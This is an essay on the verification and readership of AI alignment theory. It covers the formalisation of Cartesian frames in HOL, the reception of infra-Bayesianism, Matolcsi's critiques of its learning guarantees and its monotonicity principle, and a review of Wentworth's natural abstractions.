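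An equivalent definition of subagent uses only morphisms. Let ⊥ be the frame in which the agent picks the world and the environment has a single option. A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to choosing one column of C. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. In other words, for each column e of C there are a column f of D and a morphism (g, h) from C to D with h(f) = e.

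The ninth post distinguishes two kinds of subagent. An additive subagent is the larger agent after a commitment, with some of its rows deleted. Its Z has a single column, because nobody else has any influence. A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. Every option of the larger agent appears somewhere in its Z, so the member and the rest of the team can together do anything the whole team can.

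The decomposition theorem states that C is a subagent of D exactly when some frame M is an additive subagent of D and C is a multiplicative subagent of M. In other words, every subagent arises from a commitment followed by membership of a team, though either step may be trivial. For example, if Alice picks one of three cuisines for a dinner and Bob picks an evening of the week, then as a couple (D) they have 21 options. If they agree to eat between Monday and Thursday, 12 options remain, and this smaller agent is M. Within M, Alice (C) chooses the cuisine and treats Bob's choice of evening as part of her environment.

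For the proof, take the frame Z that makes C a subagent of D, and let M be D with every row that does not appear in Z deleted. M is an additive subagent of D because we only deleted rows. All its remaining rows appear in Z, so C is a multiplicative subagent of M. Conversely, suppose C is a subagent of M and M is a subagent of D. Every morphism from C to ⊥ splits into one from C to M and one from M to ⊥. The second splits through D, so the original morphism does too, and C is a subagent of D.

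This is convincing, but it assumes that replacing a frame with an equivalent one never changes whether it is a subagent. Such facts are tedious to prove. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* spends well over half its length showing that its two new operations respect equivalence, and at several points the proof covers one case and omits the rest as "similar".

### The formalisation in HOL

HOL is a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic. Each has a small core, called the kernel, that implements the rules of inference, and the rest of the program can construct theorems only through it. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't have to trust the person who wrote the proof.

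Ramana Kumar, who commented on the posts, most likely wrote the HOL formalisation of results from the sequence, which is in a code repository belonging to the AI company DeepMind. He is an expert on what HOL proofs guarantee. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, which he wrote with Arthan and colleagues, gave a machine-checked proof that the inference rules in the kernel of HOL Light, one member of the HOL family, are sound, and that a version of the kernel generated from their work implements those rules correctly. The file names in the Cartesian frames repository follow the conventions of HOL4, another member of the family. HOL4 has essentially the same logic as HOL Light but different code, so the soundness result supports the logic behind the formalisation more directly than it supports the program that checked it.

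The decomposition theorem is in a file called cf8Script.sml. *Cartesian Frames*, the index page of the sequence, lists twelve posts, and the theorem comes from the ninth, so the file numbers presumably start from zero. Formalising the theorem also required formalising the definitions of frames, morphisms, equivalence and subagents from earlier posts. A formal proof of this theorem does not cover every claim in the sequence. The theorems on observation and time, in the last two posts, would need their own.

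Nobody seems to have published a list of errors that the formalisation exposed. The comments under the posts record corrections, several of them to the kind of error that a proof assistant catches, but they don't show whether software or a human reader found the errors. In *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, Garrabrant wanted to show that if we replace two frames with equivalent ones, any sub-sum of the old pair is equivalent to some sub-sum of the new pair. Kumar pointed out that the end of the claim referred to the old pair, while the proof was about the new pair. Garrabrant corrected the claim and replied that the proof was right and the original claim trivial. It was trivial because every sub-sum of the old pair is equivalent to itself.

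A claim in the tenth post was missing a hypothesis. The post introduces "externalizing", which moves part of an agent's choice into the environment, and claims that this changes nothing if the agent had no influence over that part. A reader suggested that the claim needed the agent to have at least one option, and Garrabrant added the condition. An agent without options has no influence over anything, so the original claim covered it. But externalizing gives it an option. The new options are the ways of picking one element from each set in a collection, and when the collection is empty there is exactly one way, which is to pick nothing. A table with no rows becomes a table with one row, and the claim fails. The same reader noticed that another claim in the post, whose proof was "Trivial", stated a relation between two frames the wrong way round.

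None of these corrections damaged the theory, but they show that its author could omit a condition or reverse a claim while thinking the proof was obvious, as most mathematicians sometimes do. A formal proof of the decomposition theorem is strong evidence that no such mistake affects that theorem or the results it relies on.

### What the formal proof leaves open

Kumar's correction also shows the main weakness of formal checking. If someone had copied the misprinted claim into HOL, the kernel would have accepted a one-line proof of it. The file would have contained a true theorem with the right name, but the fact Garrabrant needed would have remained unproved. So a person still has to compare the formal definitions and statements with those in the posts. This is much less work than checking the proofs, which can be skipped, but it requires reading both HOL's notation and Garrabrant's, and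 it has to be repeated if he edits a post.

A formal proof of a theorem also doesn't show that the published prose proof is free of mistakes. In the corrected argument about sub-sums, one formula still applies the first frame's function to an option of the second frame, where that function is not defined. The right subscript appears a few paragraphs later, and the error is unlikely to mislead anyone. But HOL would have rejected that step, so a formal version has to differ from the text, if only by a character.

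The formal proof also does not establish whether the decomposition theorem is new. The theorem is about a relation that Garrabrant introduced to talk about agents, so an exact precedent in the literature on Chu spaces is less likely, but still possible.

Whether the definitions capture agency is an even harder question, and Garrabrant himself supplied some of the best test cases. In one, the umbrella table gets a third column, for a meteor that hits the Earth before the agent is born. That column leads to the same world, m, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore ensure a property only if it includes m, and prevent it only if it excludes m. Since no property does both, the agent controls nothing, not even whether it has an umbrella. By the formal definition, it can also observe whether the meteor hits, although it never exists in the world where that happens.

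Garrabrant solves the problem with control by using an operation called "assume", which deletes the meteor column and restores the agent's control over its umbrella. He accepts the odd result for observation. In his framework, an agent observes whatever it can make its choices depend on, so an agent with only one option observes everything, because it has no choices that could fail to depend on the right thing. An agent that can pick the world outright controls everything that is not already settled and observes nothing of interest. He acknowledged that people might find it bizarre to call the one-option agent all-seeing. Someone who uses "observe" in the ordinary sense might conclude that he has defined a different and perhaps useful concept, and the theorem that agents cannot observe what they control would then be about that concept.

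The definition of observability is also all-or-nothing. If an agent can carry out every conditional policy except one, the property in question is not observable. Real agents can rarely carry out all of them, and one of Garrabrant's aims was to find notions of input and output that tolerate approximation. Cartesian frames also assume free choice. They describe agency once someone already treats part of the world as choosing, and provide no way to find the choosers in a world that follows deterministic laws. Although the theorems have been checked in HOL, this limits what they can contribute to the original problem of an agent that is part of its world.

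### Could someone formalise infra-Bayesianism?

Nobody seems to have produced a comparable formalisation of infra-Bayesianism. One would probably be more valuable than the formalisation of Cartesian frames, because the proofs are longer and the known mistakes more serious. A proof assistant would not have accepted the faulty topology results that Kosoy and Appel later replaced. It would also have required them to use one notion of distance between measures throughout, and to state the assumption that P is not zero in every theorem that divides by P.

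The work would be considerable. Adams (2016) compares three famous formalisations with the original proofs. The 1962 proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, a result in group theory, took up 250 pages, and its formal proof of 2012 runs to 130,000 lines, or about 520 lines per page. The proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres had 300 pages and 40,000 lines of computer code, and the formal version has 500,000 lines. These are extreme cases, which mathematicians chose because the proofs were so hard to referee. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) presents case studies to support the more optimistic hypothesis that it is often feasible for authors to include machine-checked proofs with a paper. That hypothesis is about papers in general, and infra-Bayesianism is not typical, since so much of it consists of new definitions that depend on one another.

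Cartesian frames were easier to formalise than infra-Bayesianism would be, because a formaliser can test each definition on a table with four entries. For infra-Bayesianism, she could take some of the background from Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, which already covers much of measure theory and functional analysis. She would have to add sa-measures, infradistributions and belief functions herself, along with the nine conditions on belief functions and an account of arithmetic with Nirvana's infinite reward.

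AI systems that write formal proofs could do much of this work, but people would still have to compare the definitions. Mathematicians settled the basic definitions in established subjects such as number theory long ago, so a formal statement in those subjects is unlikely to mean something other than what readers expect. Belief functions have no such settled definition, so people could compare a formal definition only with the posts.

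The update rule and the duality theorem from the first main post would be a sensible place to start, since nearly everything later relies on them. If an AI system wrote the proofs, Kosoy or Appel could confirm that the formal definitions are the ones they intended, and an outside expert in convex analysis could read the same few pages of definitions without working through the five proof posts. The decision theory would take longer because someone would have to read all 28 of its definitions, which leave many more places where a formal version could be subtly easier to satisfy than the original.

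## Who read the sequences closely?

A reader who works through a long proof and finds nothing wrong usually has no reason to tell anyone, so the number of known readers of a forum sequence is a minimum. The evidence that they read it also varies in strength. Someone who points out a missing hypothesis must have compared a claim with its proof. Someone who asks about an example has read at least that example, and someone who upvotes a post may have read only the title.

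### Drafts and group readings

In their introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa thank three people. Alex Mennen commented on drafts and made them "much more comprehensible", and Turntrout and John Maxwell helped a little with editing. Mennen was probably among the closest early readers, since it is hard to make mathematics clearer without following much of it. But they thank him for clarity and don't mention the proofs, though verifying those would have been a much bigger favour and worth telling readers about.

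The group readthrough could have been a more thorough check. The authors planned to hold it on MIRIxDiscord, a chat server, where they would answer questions and look for collaborators. They invited people with "the relevant math skills" to ask for a link. Nobody seems to have published an account of who came, how far the group got or whether it found mistakes. If it did find any, the authors could have corrected the posts without leaving a public record.

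Diffractor later wrote exercises that let readers rebuild much of the theory. Anyone who solves them has proved part of it independently, which is better evidence of understanding than a comment. But useful feedback required someone to work through all of them, and Diffractor described the response as "a bit sparse".

LessWrong users also organised an event around Filan's podcast interview with Kosoy. According to the announcement, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, participants would spend an optional half hour listening to the interview or reading the transcript, then 90 minutes in discussion. The event may have brought the theory some readers, but people could take part without reading the posts.

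### "Only three people in the world"

The lowest estimate of the readership comes secondhand from Kosoy. David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, spent three and a half months with Kosoy as his mentor in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Near the end, in February 2023, he published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He wrote that he had not come close to understanding the theory in real detail, and added that according to Kosoy there were "only three people in the world who fully understand the infra-Bayesian sequence".

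In the comments under the review, a reader asked who the third person was, after Kosoy and Diffractor. Someone replied "now?" with a link to Matolcsi's own profile, although he had just ruled himself out. Nobody seems to have named the third person publicly.

The remark is weak evidence for an exact number. Matolcsi reported it in passing, and "fully understand" could mean anything from following every proof to being able to extend the theory. Kosoy would know who had asked her hard questions, but not about a mathematician who read the posts and never wrote to her. But if she was roughly right, and two of the three were the authors, at most one other person could have checked the whole sequence, and that person may have been a student or a close colleague.

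Some papers in established mathematics have only about five readers, according to one of Greiffenhagen's editors, so a readership of three is not scandalous in itself. But an editor handling such a paper can try to find a referee among the readers who did not write it, and for infra-Bayesianism there was perhaps one candidate.

Matolcsi's experience is better evidence than the remark. He had the right training, months to study the subject and an author who mentored him and answered his questions, but he was still far from understanding it in detail at the end. An outside expert would have had no such mentor and less reason to persist.

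A reader had raised the same problem in a 2022 comment asking one of the field's founders for an opinion of infra-Bayesianism. The reader would have preferred to evaluate Kosoy's claims directly, but thought that very few people could, and that the theory had received very little discussion as a result. The reader added that those who did discuss it seemed reasonably impressed. This is some evidence in the theory's favour, but it is weaker than it seems, because people who give up on a sequence early rarely comment on it.

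### Readers who explained the theory to others

Summarising a sequence requires reading at least the main text, and some people who summarised infra-Bayesianism described how well they understood it. One of them, writing for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, said that thanks to Filan's interview they had "finally understood this sequence enough" to write about it, but that they still did not understand it that well.

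In the discussion that followed, the summariser engaged seriously with the definitions, asking whether one could reverse both parts of the Nirvana trick by judging each policy by its best case and making a contradicted prediction infinitely bad. One author confirmed that the agent would then behave the same way. Someone who knew only the slogan about worst cases would be unlikely to think of this question, but it requires no knowledge of the proofs.

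The summariser was less sure about novelty. In the draft, the summariser credited infra-Bayesianism with showing how to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty, and Kosoy replied that this was already in the literature. She saw the contribution as combining it with reinforcement learning theory and applying it to problems like Newcomb's. So even a careful reader had to rely on an author to say what was new. The closest exchange to an independent novelty check began with a commenter who had a related paper on pessimistic agents and thought the two projects were very similar. Kosoy looked at the paper and pointed out that its results assumed realizability. The commenter agreed that the results were very different in kind, but maintained that the rules for choosing actions were similar.

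Adam Shimi published the first long explanation by someone other than the authors, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January 2021. He wanted to connect the authors' intuitions to their results, and he told readers he would not explain every proof, partly because he was not sure he understood them all. Another commenter tried to explain infradistributions and got as far as the update rule. The commenter wrote that one cannot simply update every distribution in the set because of "[reasons i am forgetting]". The coin example in the introduction explains those reasons.

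*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2022 post by a blogger called Jan, calls engaging with Kosoy's work "a rite of passage" in AI safety. This suggests that many people started reading it, but it isn't evidence that many finished. Jan also discusses how a clever opponent can hide a false conclusion in a sufficiently long and complicated argument, then writes "Why am I bringing this up? No reason in particular" just before turning to infra-Bayesianism.

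Mathematicians outside the field could have found the theory on nLab, a wiki used mainly by mathematicians. Its short entry, last revised in May 2023, gives a definition and no theorems. In the wiki's discussion forum, a commenter criticised the entry's spelling, a missing hyphen and the way it cited Kosoy and Appel, and doubted that an "-ism" could be an extension of a kind of reasoning. The commenter could have made these points without reading any of the sequence.

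### What the votes measure

Readers' votes give each post a score, and the scores in LessWrong's index fall steeply as the posts become more technical.

| Post | Points |
|---|---|
| Beginner-friendly video series (2022) | 140 |
| Job offer for someone to help communicate the theory (2022) | 130 |
| Introduction to the sequence (2020) | 111 |
| Matolcsi's critical review (2023) | 109 |
| *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the first main post (2020) | 41 |
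| *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the second main post (2020) | 22 |
| Technical companion to Matolcsi's review (2023) | 9 |
| Each of the five proof posts (2020) | 8 |

The first main post scored about a third as high as the introduction, and the second about half as high as the first, but these ratios don't measure how many readers continued. Votes from established LessWrong users count for more than one point, so 8 points may come from two or three people. All five proof posts have the same score, which suggests that a few people upvoted them as a set. Readers can also finish a post without voting, or vote for one because they are glad somebody is working on the problem.

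Matolcsi's two posts show how little a score depends on the amount of work in a post. He published them at the same time, and the general review got twelve times as many points as the technical companion, which set out the learning guarantees in detail. The job offer's score is an even weaker measure of readership. This proposal to hire someone to explain infra-Bayesianism got more points than the authors' own introduction, so many voters probably wanted to understand the theory but did not yet.

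### The annual review and the peer-review experiment

Each year, LessWrong users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on them. One of the two goals stated in *2020 Review* is to improve the community's long-term "feedback and reward cycle". According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts, and the 121 that received at least one review went on to the final vote. In that vote, 211 users cast 2,877 votes, about 24 per post, on whether a post had made a significant intellectual contribution. A voter could judge a post's importance without having checked a proof.

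Reviewers were free to examine posts in more depth. LessWrong's team paid them $3,600 in prizes and separately hired one person to write in-depth reviews. That person's comments on a post about betting helped establish exactly where its mathematics worked. Kosoy won $400, the third-largest reviewer prize, partly for reviewing someone else's theoretical post. She was one of the people best able to review difficult mathematics on the site, but she could hardly review her own work independently.

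The introduction to infra-Bayesianism received two reviews. One appears to be Diffractor's own. It still endorses the post and says that the Nirvana trick, once a "weird hack that happens to work", now follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. The other reviewer called the sequence a favourite among the agent foundations work of 2020, "and I say this without actually understanding it". Filan replied to this reviewer with a link to his interview. The reviewer had grasped the main idea and found it a productive metaphor for how brains work, but reasonably objected that the theory still relies on physically impossible operations, such as computing over all possible hypotheses. This review is useful for judging the sequence's relevance, but the reviewer did not understand the work well enough to judge its correctness, and neither review discusses whether the proofs are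 valid.

Shimi was also associated with a peer review experiment on the Alignment Forum, meant to give selected posts a more careful public reading than ordinary comments did. It does not seem to have produced a check of the proofs in either sequence. His *Unwrapped* post better shows what such a review of infra-Bayesianism could have achieved, because he put a lot of effort into it and still did not vouch for all the proofs.

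### The readers of Cartesian frames

As far as the published record shows, the annual review gave Cartesian frames no more scrutiny. *2020 Review Article*, a 2022 survey of the posts that had received enough votes, gives one sentence to each theory and, for Garrabrant's sequence, states only that he introduced Cartesian frames.

The comments are much better evidence of close reading. Kumar must have compared the claim about sub-sums with its proof to correct it, and the reader who found the missing condition in the tenth post had to consider an agent with no options. Both corrections concern late posts that nobody could follow without the earlier definitions, so these readers had probably worked through much of the sequence before them. The HOL formalisation, most likely also Kumar's, required even closer reading. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild must also have studied the theory carefully,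 since they rewrote it for philosophers, though they did so as Garrabrant's coauthors.

This is still only a handful of people, and Kumar may have done much of the checking. But he was an expert on formal proof before he read the sequence and did not learn the subject as Garrabrant's student, so he is closer to an outside expert than Matolcsi, whom Kosoy mentored. The Cartesian frames sequence was also easier to read closely because its proofs were beside its claims. A reader could check several claims in an evening and report a mistake the same night. A reader who suspected a mistake in the infra-Bayesian decision theory would first have had to learn what a belief function was and then find the right proof post among five.

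## What did close critical readers find?

The most detailed published criticism of infra-Bayesianism seems to be by David Matolcsi, who was not an outside expert, because Kosoy had mentored him. His verdict was mostly negative, and he planned to look into other approaches afterwards. Having Kosoy as a mentor would normally make a reader too kind to her work, so it is little reason to doubt his criticisms. It is a stronger reason for caution where he repeats one of her theorems without a proof.

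His general review considers how far the theory helps with the problems that motivated it. The technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), works out what an infra-Bayesian learner can guarantee when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world.

### Many definitions, few theorems about agents

After reading the problem statements and the many formulas that followed, Matolcsi had assumed that the formalism solved a large part of those problems. He found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few good properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and were false or unproven for AIXI. He did not blame the authors, since only two people had worked on these hard problems for a few years. By his account, Kosoy agreed that there was not yet strong evidence that the framework would be especially fruitful, but she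 still thought it was the best approach available.

In the comments, she named one property of the kind he wanted. An infra-Bayesian learner that repeatedly plays a Newcomb-like game provably converges to the best achievable reward if the game is pseudocausal, whereas a classical reinforcement learner can fail to. She added that the theory only sets a standard for learners to meet, and that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the general case.

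She was replying to another reader, who thought the Nirvana trick was a sham. The reader argued that giving a case infinite reward so that the minimum ignores it is the same as crossing the case out by hand, so the theory recommends taking one box only because someone wrote that answer in. Kosoy answered that a newer version doesn't need Nirvana because it assigns zero probability to everything that would follow a contradicted prediction. This answers the complaint about infinite rewards better than the complaint about crossing cases out. She now leaned towards thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, where the trick fails, because they would have to act on a hypothesis after seeing something it rules out, and a learner has to discard such a hypothesis. She suspected that an impossibility theorem was "lurking there" but did not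 have one. The reader expected more of a learning agent and decided not to study the theory in depth. Kosoy later corrected part of her answer after her spouse noticed that it misdescribed infra-Bayesian physicalism, her own later extension of the theory.

Matolcsi was satisfied with the treatment of Newcomb's problem but more concerned about problems the theory does not address. AIXI has an uncomputable prior and learns impossibly slowly, and both defects remain in any infra-Bayesian agent general enough to be interesting. In his view, AIXI's worst defect as a model of a real agent is how it handles traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. An agent that avoids every possible trap may never try anything, but without that caution it may soon destroy itself. Kosoy never claimed that infra-Bayesianism solves this, and her ideas for a separate theory were still unexplored.

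Matolcsi also doubted that any theory of ideal agents would help. His example was Napoleon, who very loosely approximated a rational agent because he had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Matolcsi did not think the British generals would have predicted Napoleon's movements any better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisation. He expected the first dangerous AI systems to be just as far from the ideal. Kosoy hopes that people will either build AI deliberately on principles they understand, or develop a theory of deep learning good enough to show in what sense trained networks approximate the ideal. Matolcsi thought both unlikely to happen in time. Knowing every proof in the sequence would not be enough to settle this disagreement, because it is about the future of AI.

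### A policy that learns every bandit and fails on 0, 1, 0, 1

The companion post starts from classical reinforcement learning. Each turn, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and suffers a loss. Each turn counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1, so the agent cares about roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) turns. Write L for the average loss per turn with these weights. The regret of a policy π in an environment e is

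Reg(π, e) = L(π, e) − min_π′ L(π′, e),

which is how much worse π does than the best policy for e. A class of environments is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret in every environment of the class goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. An agent that lives long enough can then afford to find out which environment it is in.

Traps make a class of environments unlearnable. If one environment sends the agent to heaven for choosing A on its first turn and to hell for choosing B, and another does the reverse, no policy has low regret in both. Matolcsi sets these classes aside and begins with bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the current action, as with a row of slot machines. Any class of bandits is learnable.

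Suppose that action A has a loss of 0 and action B has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes. The agent should play A. Now consider a policy that starts with B, keeps playing B as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to A once the pattern breaks. In a bandit the pattern soon breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the agent plays B for an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 turns, and no other bandit raises this figure much. Over a life of about 1,000 turns, the regret is around 0.002, and it goes to 0 as the life gets longer. By the formal definition, this policy has learned the bandits, but it plays B forever in a world where the observations always alternate.

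Matolcsi admitted that the example feels contrived, because it is hard to see why training would produce such an agent. But he was looking for provable guarantees, and one counterexample is enough to show that low regret inside a class does not provide them outside it.

Enlarging the class of environments doesn't remove the flaw, because a policy can still fail on a sequence that the larger class leaves out. Suppose the class includes environments with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. One of these produces the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the class must handle it. Matolcsi's example of a sequence left out uses the square-free numbers, those not divisible by any square greater than 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). The observation is 1 at these positions and 0 everywhere else. The sequence follows a simple rule,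 but every hypothesis in the class assigns an extremely low probability to a long stretch of it, so failing on it adds almost nothing to the regret.

### What the infra-Bayesian guarantee adds

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are now called laws, which is the newer name for belief functions. A law Λ permits a set of environments, and its regret compares worst cases:

Reg(π, Λ) = max L(π, e) − min_π′ max L(π′, e),

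where both maxima are over the environments e that Λ permits.

The law that any observation may come at any time permits the alternating sequence. On that sequence, the flawed policy loses 1 every turn, while a policy that always plays A loses nothing. The flawed policy's regret is therefore 1, and no policy that learns a class containing this law can have the flaw. On this example, the infra-Bayesian learner does better than the classical one, even though its hypotheses don't include the true environment.

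But Matolcsi found that the flaw comes back if the agent's loss also depends on what it observes. Suppose, for illustration, that observing a 1 adds 3 to the loss from the action. If Murphy keeps up the alternating pattern to fool the agent, the agent loses 1 a turn by playing B and an average of 1.5 from the observations, or 2.5 in total. If Murphy shows a 1 every turn, the pattern breaks immediately and the agent switches to A, but it loses 3 a turn from the observations. The worst case is therefore the run of 1s, where the flawed policy does almost exactly as well as the sensible one, so its regret is close to 0.

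If this agent then faces a world that alternates, it loses 2.5 a turn when it could have lost 1.5. This does not violate the guarantee, because the only bandit-like law that permits an alternating world is the one that permits everything, and under that law the guarantee is only that the agent will lose no more than 3.

More detailed laws give better protection. One such law says that the observation is 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9, and leaves the other positions unconstrained. Two thirds of positions are unconstrained, so a sensible agent loses at most 2 a turn. Suppose an agent has a flaw triggered by the square-free sequence. The law permits that sequence, which has a 1 at about 61% of positions, so Murphy can use it to inflict a loss of 0.61 × 3 + 1, or about 2.8. The regret is about 0.8, so a policy that learns this law cannot have the flaw, even though the law describes the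 square-free sequence only roughly. According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a fairly small collection of laws could come this close to every world an agent is likely to meet. Nobody had shown that such a collection exists, or said precisely what "likely to meet" means.

### The hot stove

Matolcsi illustrated the remaining weakness with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent expects the worst from anything its laws don't cover. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws explains this luck, and the agent values the luck more than an unburnt hand, so Murphy cannot have sent it as a trick. No guarantee covers this situation, and the agent concludes, "I might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove."

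Kosoy called this a misinterpretation in a comment under the post, arguing that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, and that learning is impossible without exploration. Kosoy added that early chemists may also have looked foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring the stove. He found it weird that a change in the weather could cancel a guarantee about something the agent had already learned.

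Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove. She thought a natural algorithm would not do it, because such algorithms follow the best policy for some hypothesis that still seems plausible. To try to rule it out, she proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a "robustly optimal" policy. Such a policy is a limit of optimal policies as a small amount of noise shrinks to nothing. She conjectured that the best policy on average, given a prior over laws, would meet this requirement.

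In a follow-up she withdrew the proposal, writing that it "makes no sense". Two laws, one more specific than the other, can both be true of the same world, and in general no policy is optimal for both. In a small example she built, good observations add 0 to the agent's loss and bad ones add 1, while action a adds 0 and action b adds 0.1. Under the law that permits everything, an agent that plays b whenever something good has happened does as well as one that always plays a, because Murphy would never let anything good happen. Noise does not fully solve the problem, because under a more specific law b might cause the good observations. She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because with a rich enough prior it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

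This thread is the most productive exchange between a critic and an author in the published record of infra-Bayesianism. In it, a concrete objection led to a new definition, a conjecture and a refutation.

Matolcsi also examined the best remedy he had heard of, which is to add laws that limit the average harm to the agent from events unrelated to the stove, so that good luck could be explained. If the average is over a fixed number of turns, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will violate every such law. If the average is over the agent's whole life, the law has to include γ, and then learnability fails. For example, a law could have the stove burn the agent for the first half of its life and then turn things to gold, and the agent would have to spend half its life testing this, however long it lived.

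### Why "pretty weak", and why plausible

The guarantees so far cover any policy with low regret. Matolcsi also considered the single best policy given a prior, and found that false promises could deceive it. In one example, the observations repeatedly spell out, in Morse code, that the agent will receive a large reward if it plays the costly action for a while. The reward never comes, and a new message contains an apology and another promise. If the prior assigns high probability to laws under which such messages are true, and little to any other explanation for them, the agent keeps complying for a substantial part of its life. This happens to both classical and infra-Bayesian agents.

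A prior that favours simple hypotheses might avoid the problem, but it might also do so for classical agents. Matolcsi cites a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor inside AIXI, which gives shorter programs more weight. They showed that if every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, the predictor learns this even when no program can produce the odd-numbered bits. This is a classical method learning a partial pattern in a world too complex to model, which was a main motivation for infra-Bayesianism. Matolcsi did not know whether the result extends to agents whose actions matter, and a version with random even bits was still open.

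So he described the guarantees that anyone could currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents as "pretty weak". They probably exclude obviously foolish behaviour only with a very broad class of detailed laws. He still thought the theory plausibly brings the problem closer to a solution, because a law can protect an agent even if it fits the world only roughly, which a classical hypothesis isn't guaranteed to do. He doubted that anyone could say which classes of laws are both rich enough and small enough for a real agent. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that deep learning, a simple method that works in many domains, is evidence that some prior is both rich and tractable. This is a reasonable guess that has not been proved for infra-Bayesian agents.

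### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021 and Kosoy explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). AIXI prefers short programs that output its own observations. Such a program has to contain the laws of physics and directions for finding this one agent in the universe, which may be much longer than the laws. Physicalism's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, and its agents value a universe according to which computations run in it. Matolcsi liked that this also answers an unrelated question. An agent that cares about people may not know what to care about once it learns that people are made of atoms, but a list of valuable computations stays the same when physics changes.

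The mathematics does not allow any computation to have negative value, a restriction called the monotonicity principle. In Matolcsi's example, an agent that follows this principle would create a hell and torment people for aeons in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment counts as nothing. Kosoy knew about the problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so any region used for a hell could not be used for something better. He replied that the agent would still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if this let it colonise space slightly sooner. Kosoy accepted that her counterarguments might be completely wrong, but thought working out the mathematics was a better way to find out than philosophical argument. Matolcsi saw no way to remove the principle without rebuilding the framework, and considered physicalism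 a failure. In April 2023 he argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle under a relatively natural extra assumption.

The principle follows from the definitions, not from a correctable error in the proof, so it is evidence that the definitions do not capture what people value.

### Correctness and novelty in Matolcsi's two posts

Almost all the criticisms above concern relevance rather than correctness. Matolcsi reported no false theorem in the 2020 sequence, but he did not test most of it. He proved for himself that infra-Bayesian versions of bandits are learnable, along with several basic facts about regret, but relied on Kosoy for the more general result about finite-state laws. His laws are sets of ordinary probability distributions, without the additional constants that the first main post introduces, so he did not need the duality theorem or the update rule,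 and errors in either would not affect his post. He also wrote that he was not fully convinced that physicalism's account of simplicity contained no hidden "sleight of hand", and he left this doubt about correctness unresolved. The basic objects of that theory are so complicated that he struggled to calculate even the simplest example.

To assess novelty, he compared the infra-Bayesian definitions with their classical counterparts, using Lattimore and Szepesvári's standard textbook on bandits. This shows what the theory adds to classical learning theory, but not whether researchers in robust control or imprecise probability had already proved the same theorems.

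### A review that rebuilt the proofs

Another 2023 review, of a different body of forum posts, went much further in checking correctness. The posts were by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had been writing for several years about what he calls natural abstractions. He argues that very different minds, including artificial ones, will mostly learn the same concepts, because only a little of the detail in any physical system has effects far away. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) set out his claims one by one and tried to turn the central arguments into formal theorems. They wrote as critics, though they checked their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft.

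Wentworth stated most of his definitions and proofs informally, and the reviewers warned that careless readers could easily confuse conjectures with results. They found that his claims varied widely in how well they were established.

| Claim | State of the proof in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Chan wrote a formal proof |
| Generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, on when a system with a short summary has a simple probability distribution | Lang wrote a formal proof, with some technical conditions still to clarify |
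| The telephone theorem's abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system share | Sketch only; the reviewers were not sure that a proof exists |
| The smallest hidden variable that explains all correlations in a system contains only such shared information | Informal argument |
| Natural abstractions give rise to such simple distributions | Wentworth had mentioned a proof, but it was wrong |
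| Information relevant far away has a summary much smaller than the system | Wentworth had called it "basically proven", but no theorem covered the size of the summary |

The telephone theorem is about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message that people whisper down a line. The amount of information a variable carries about the start of the chain can only decrease or stay the same at each link. It cannot fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. The theorem shows that the remaining information is carried by a quantity that, in the limit, passes along the chain unchanged.

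Even the theorems that held up gave Wentworth's programme less support than readers might assume. The telephone theorem covers only infinite distances, while most useful concepts matter at moderate ones. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but no trace of it survives in another galaxy. The definitions also depend on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of some point, each one's position carries information about the other's. Chan and colleagues pointed out that this shared information disappears if one instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. No theorem yet implied that different minds learn the same concepts.

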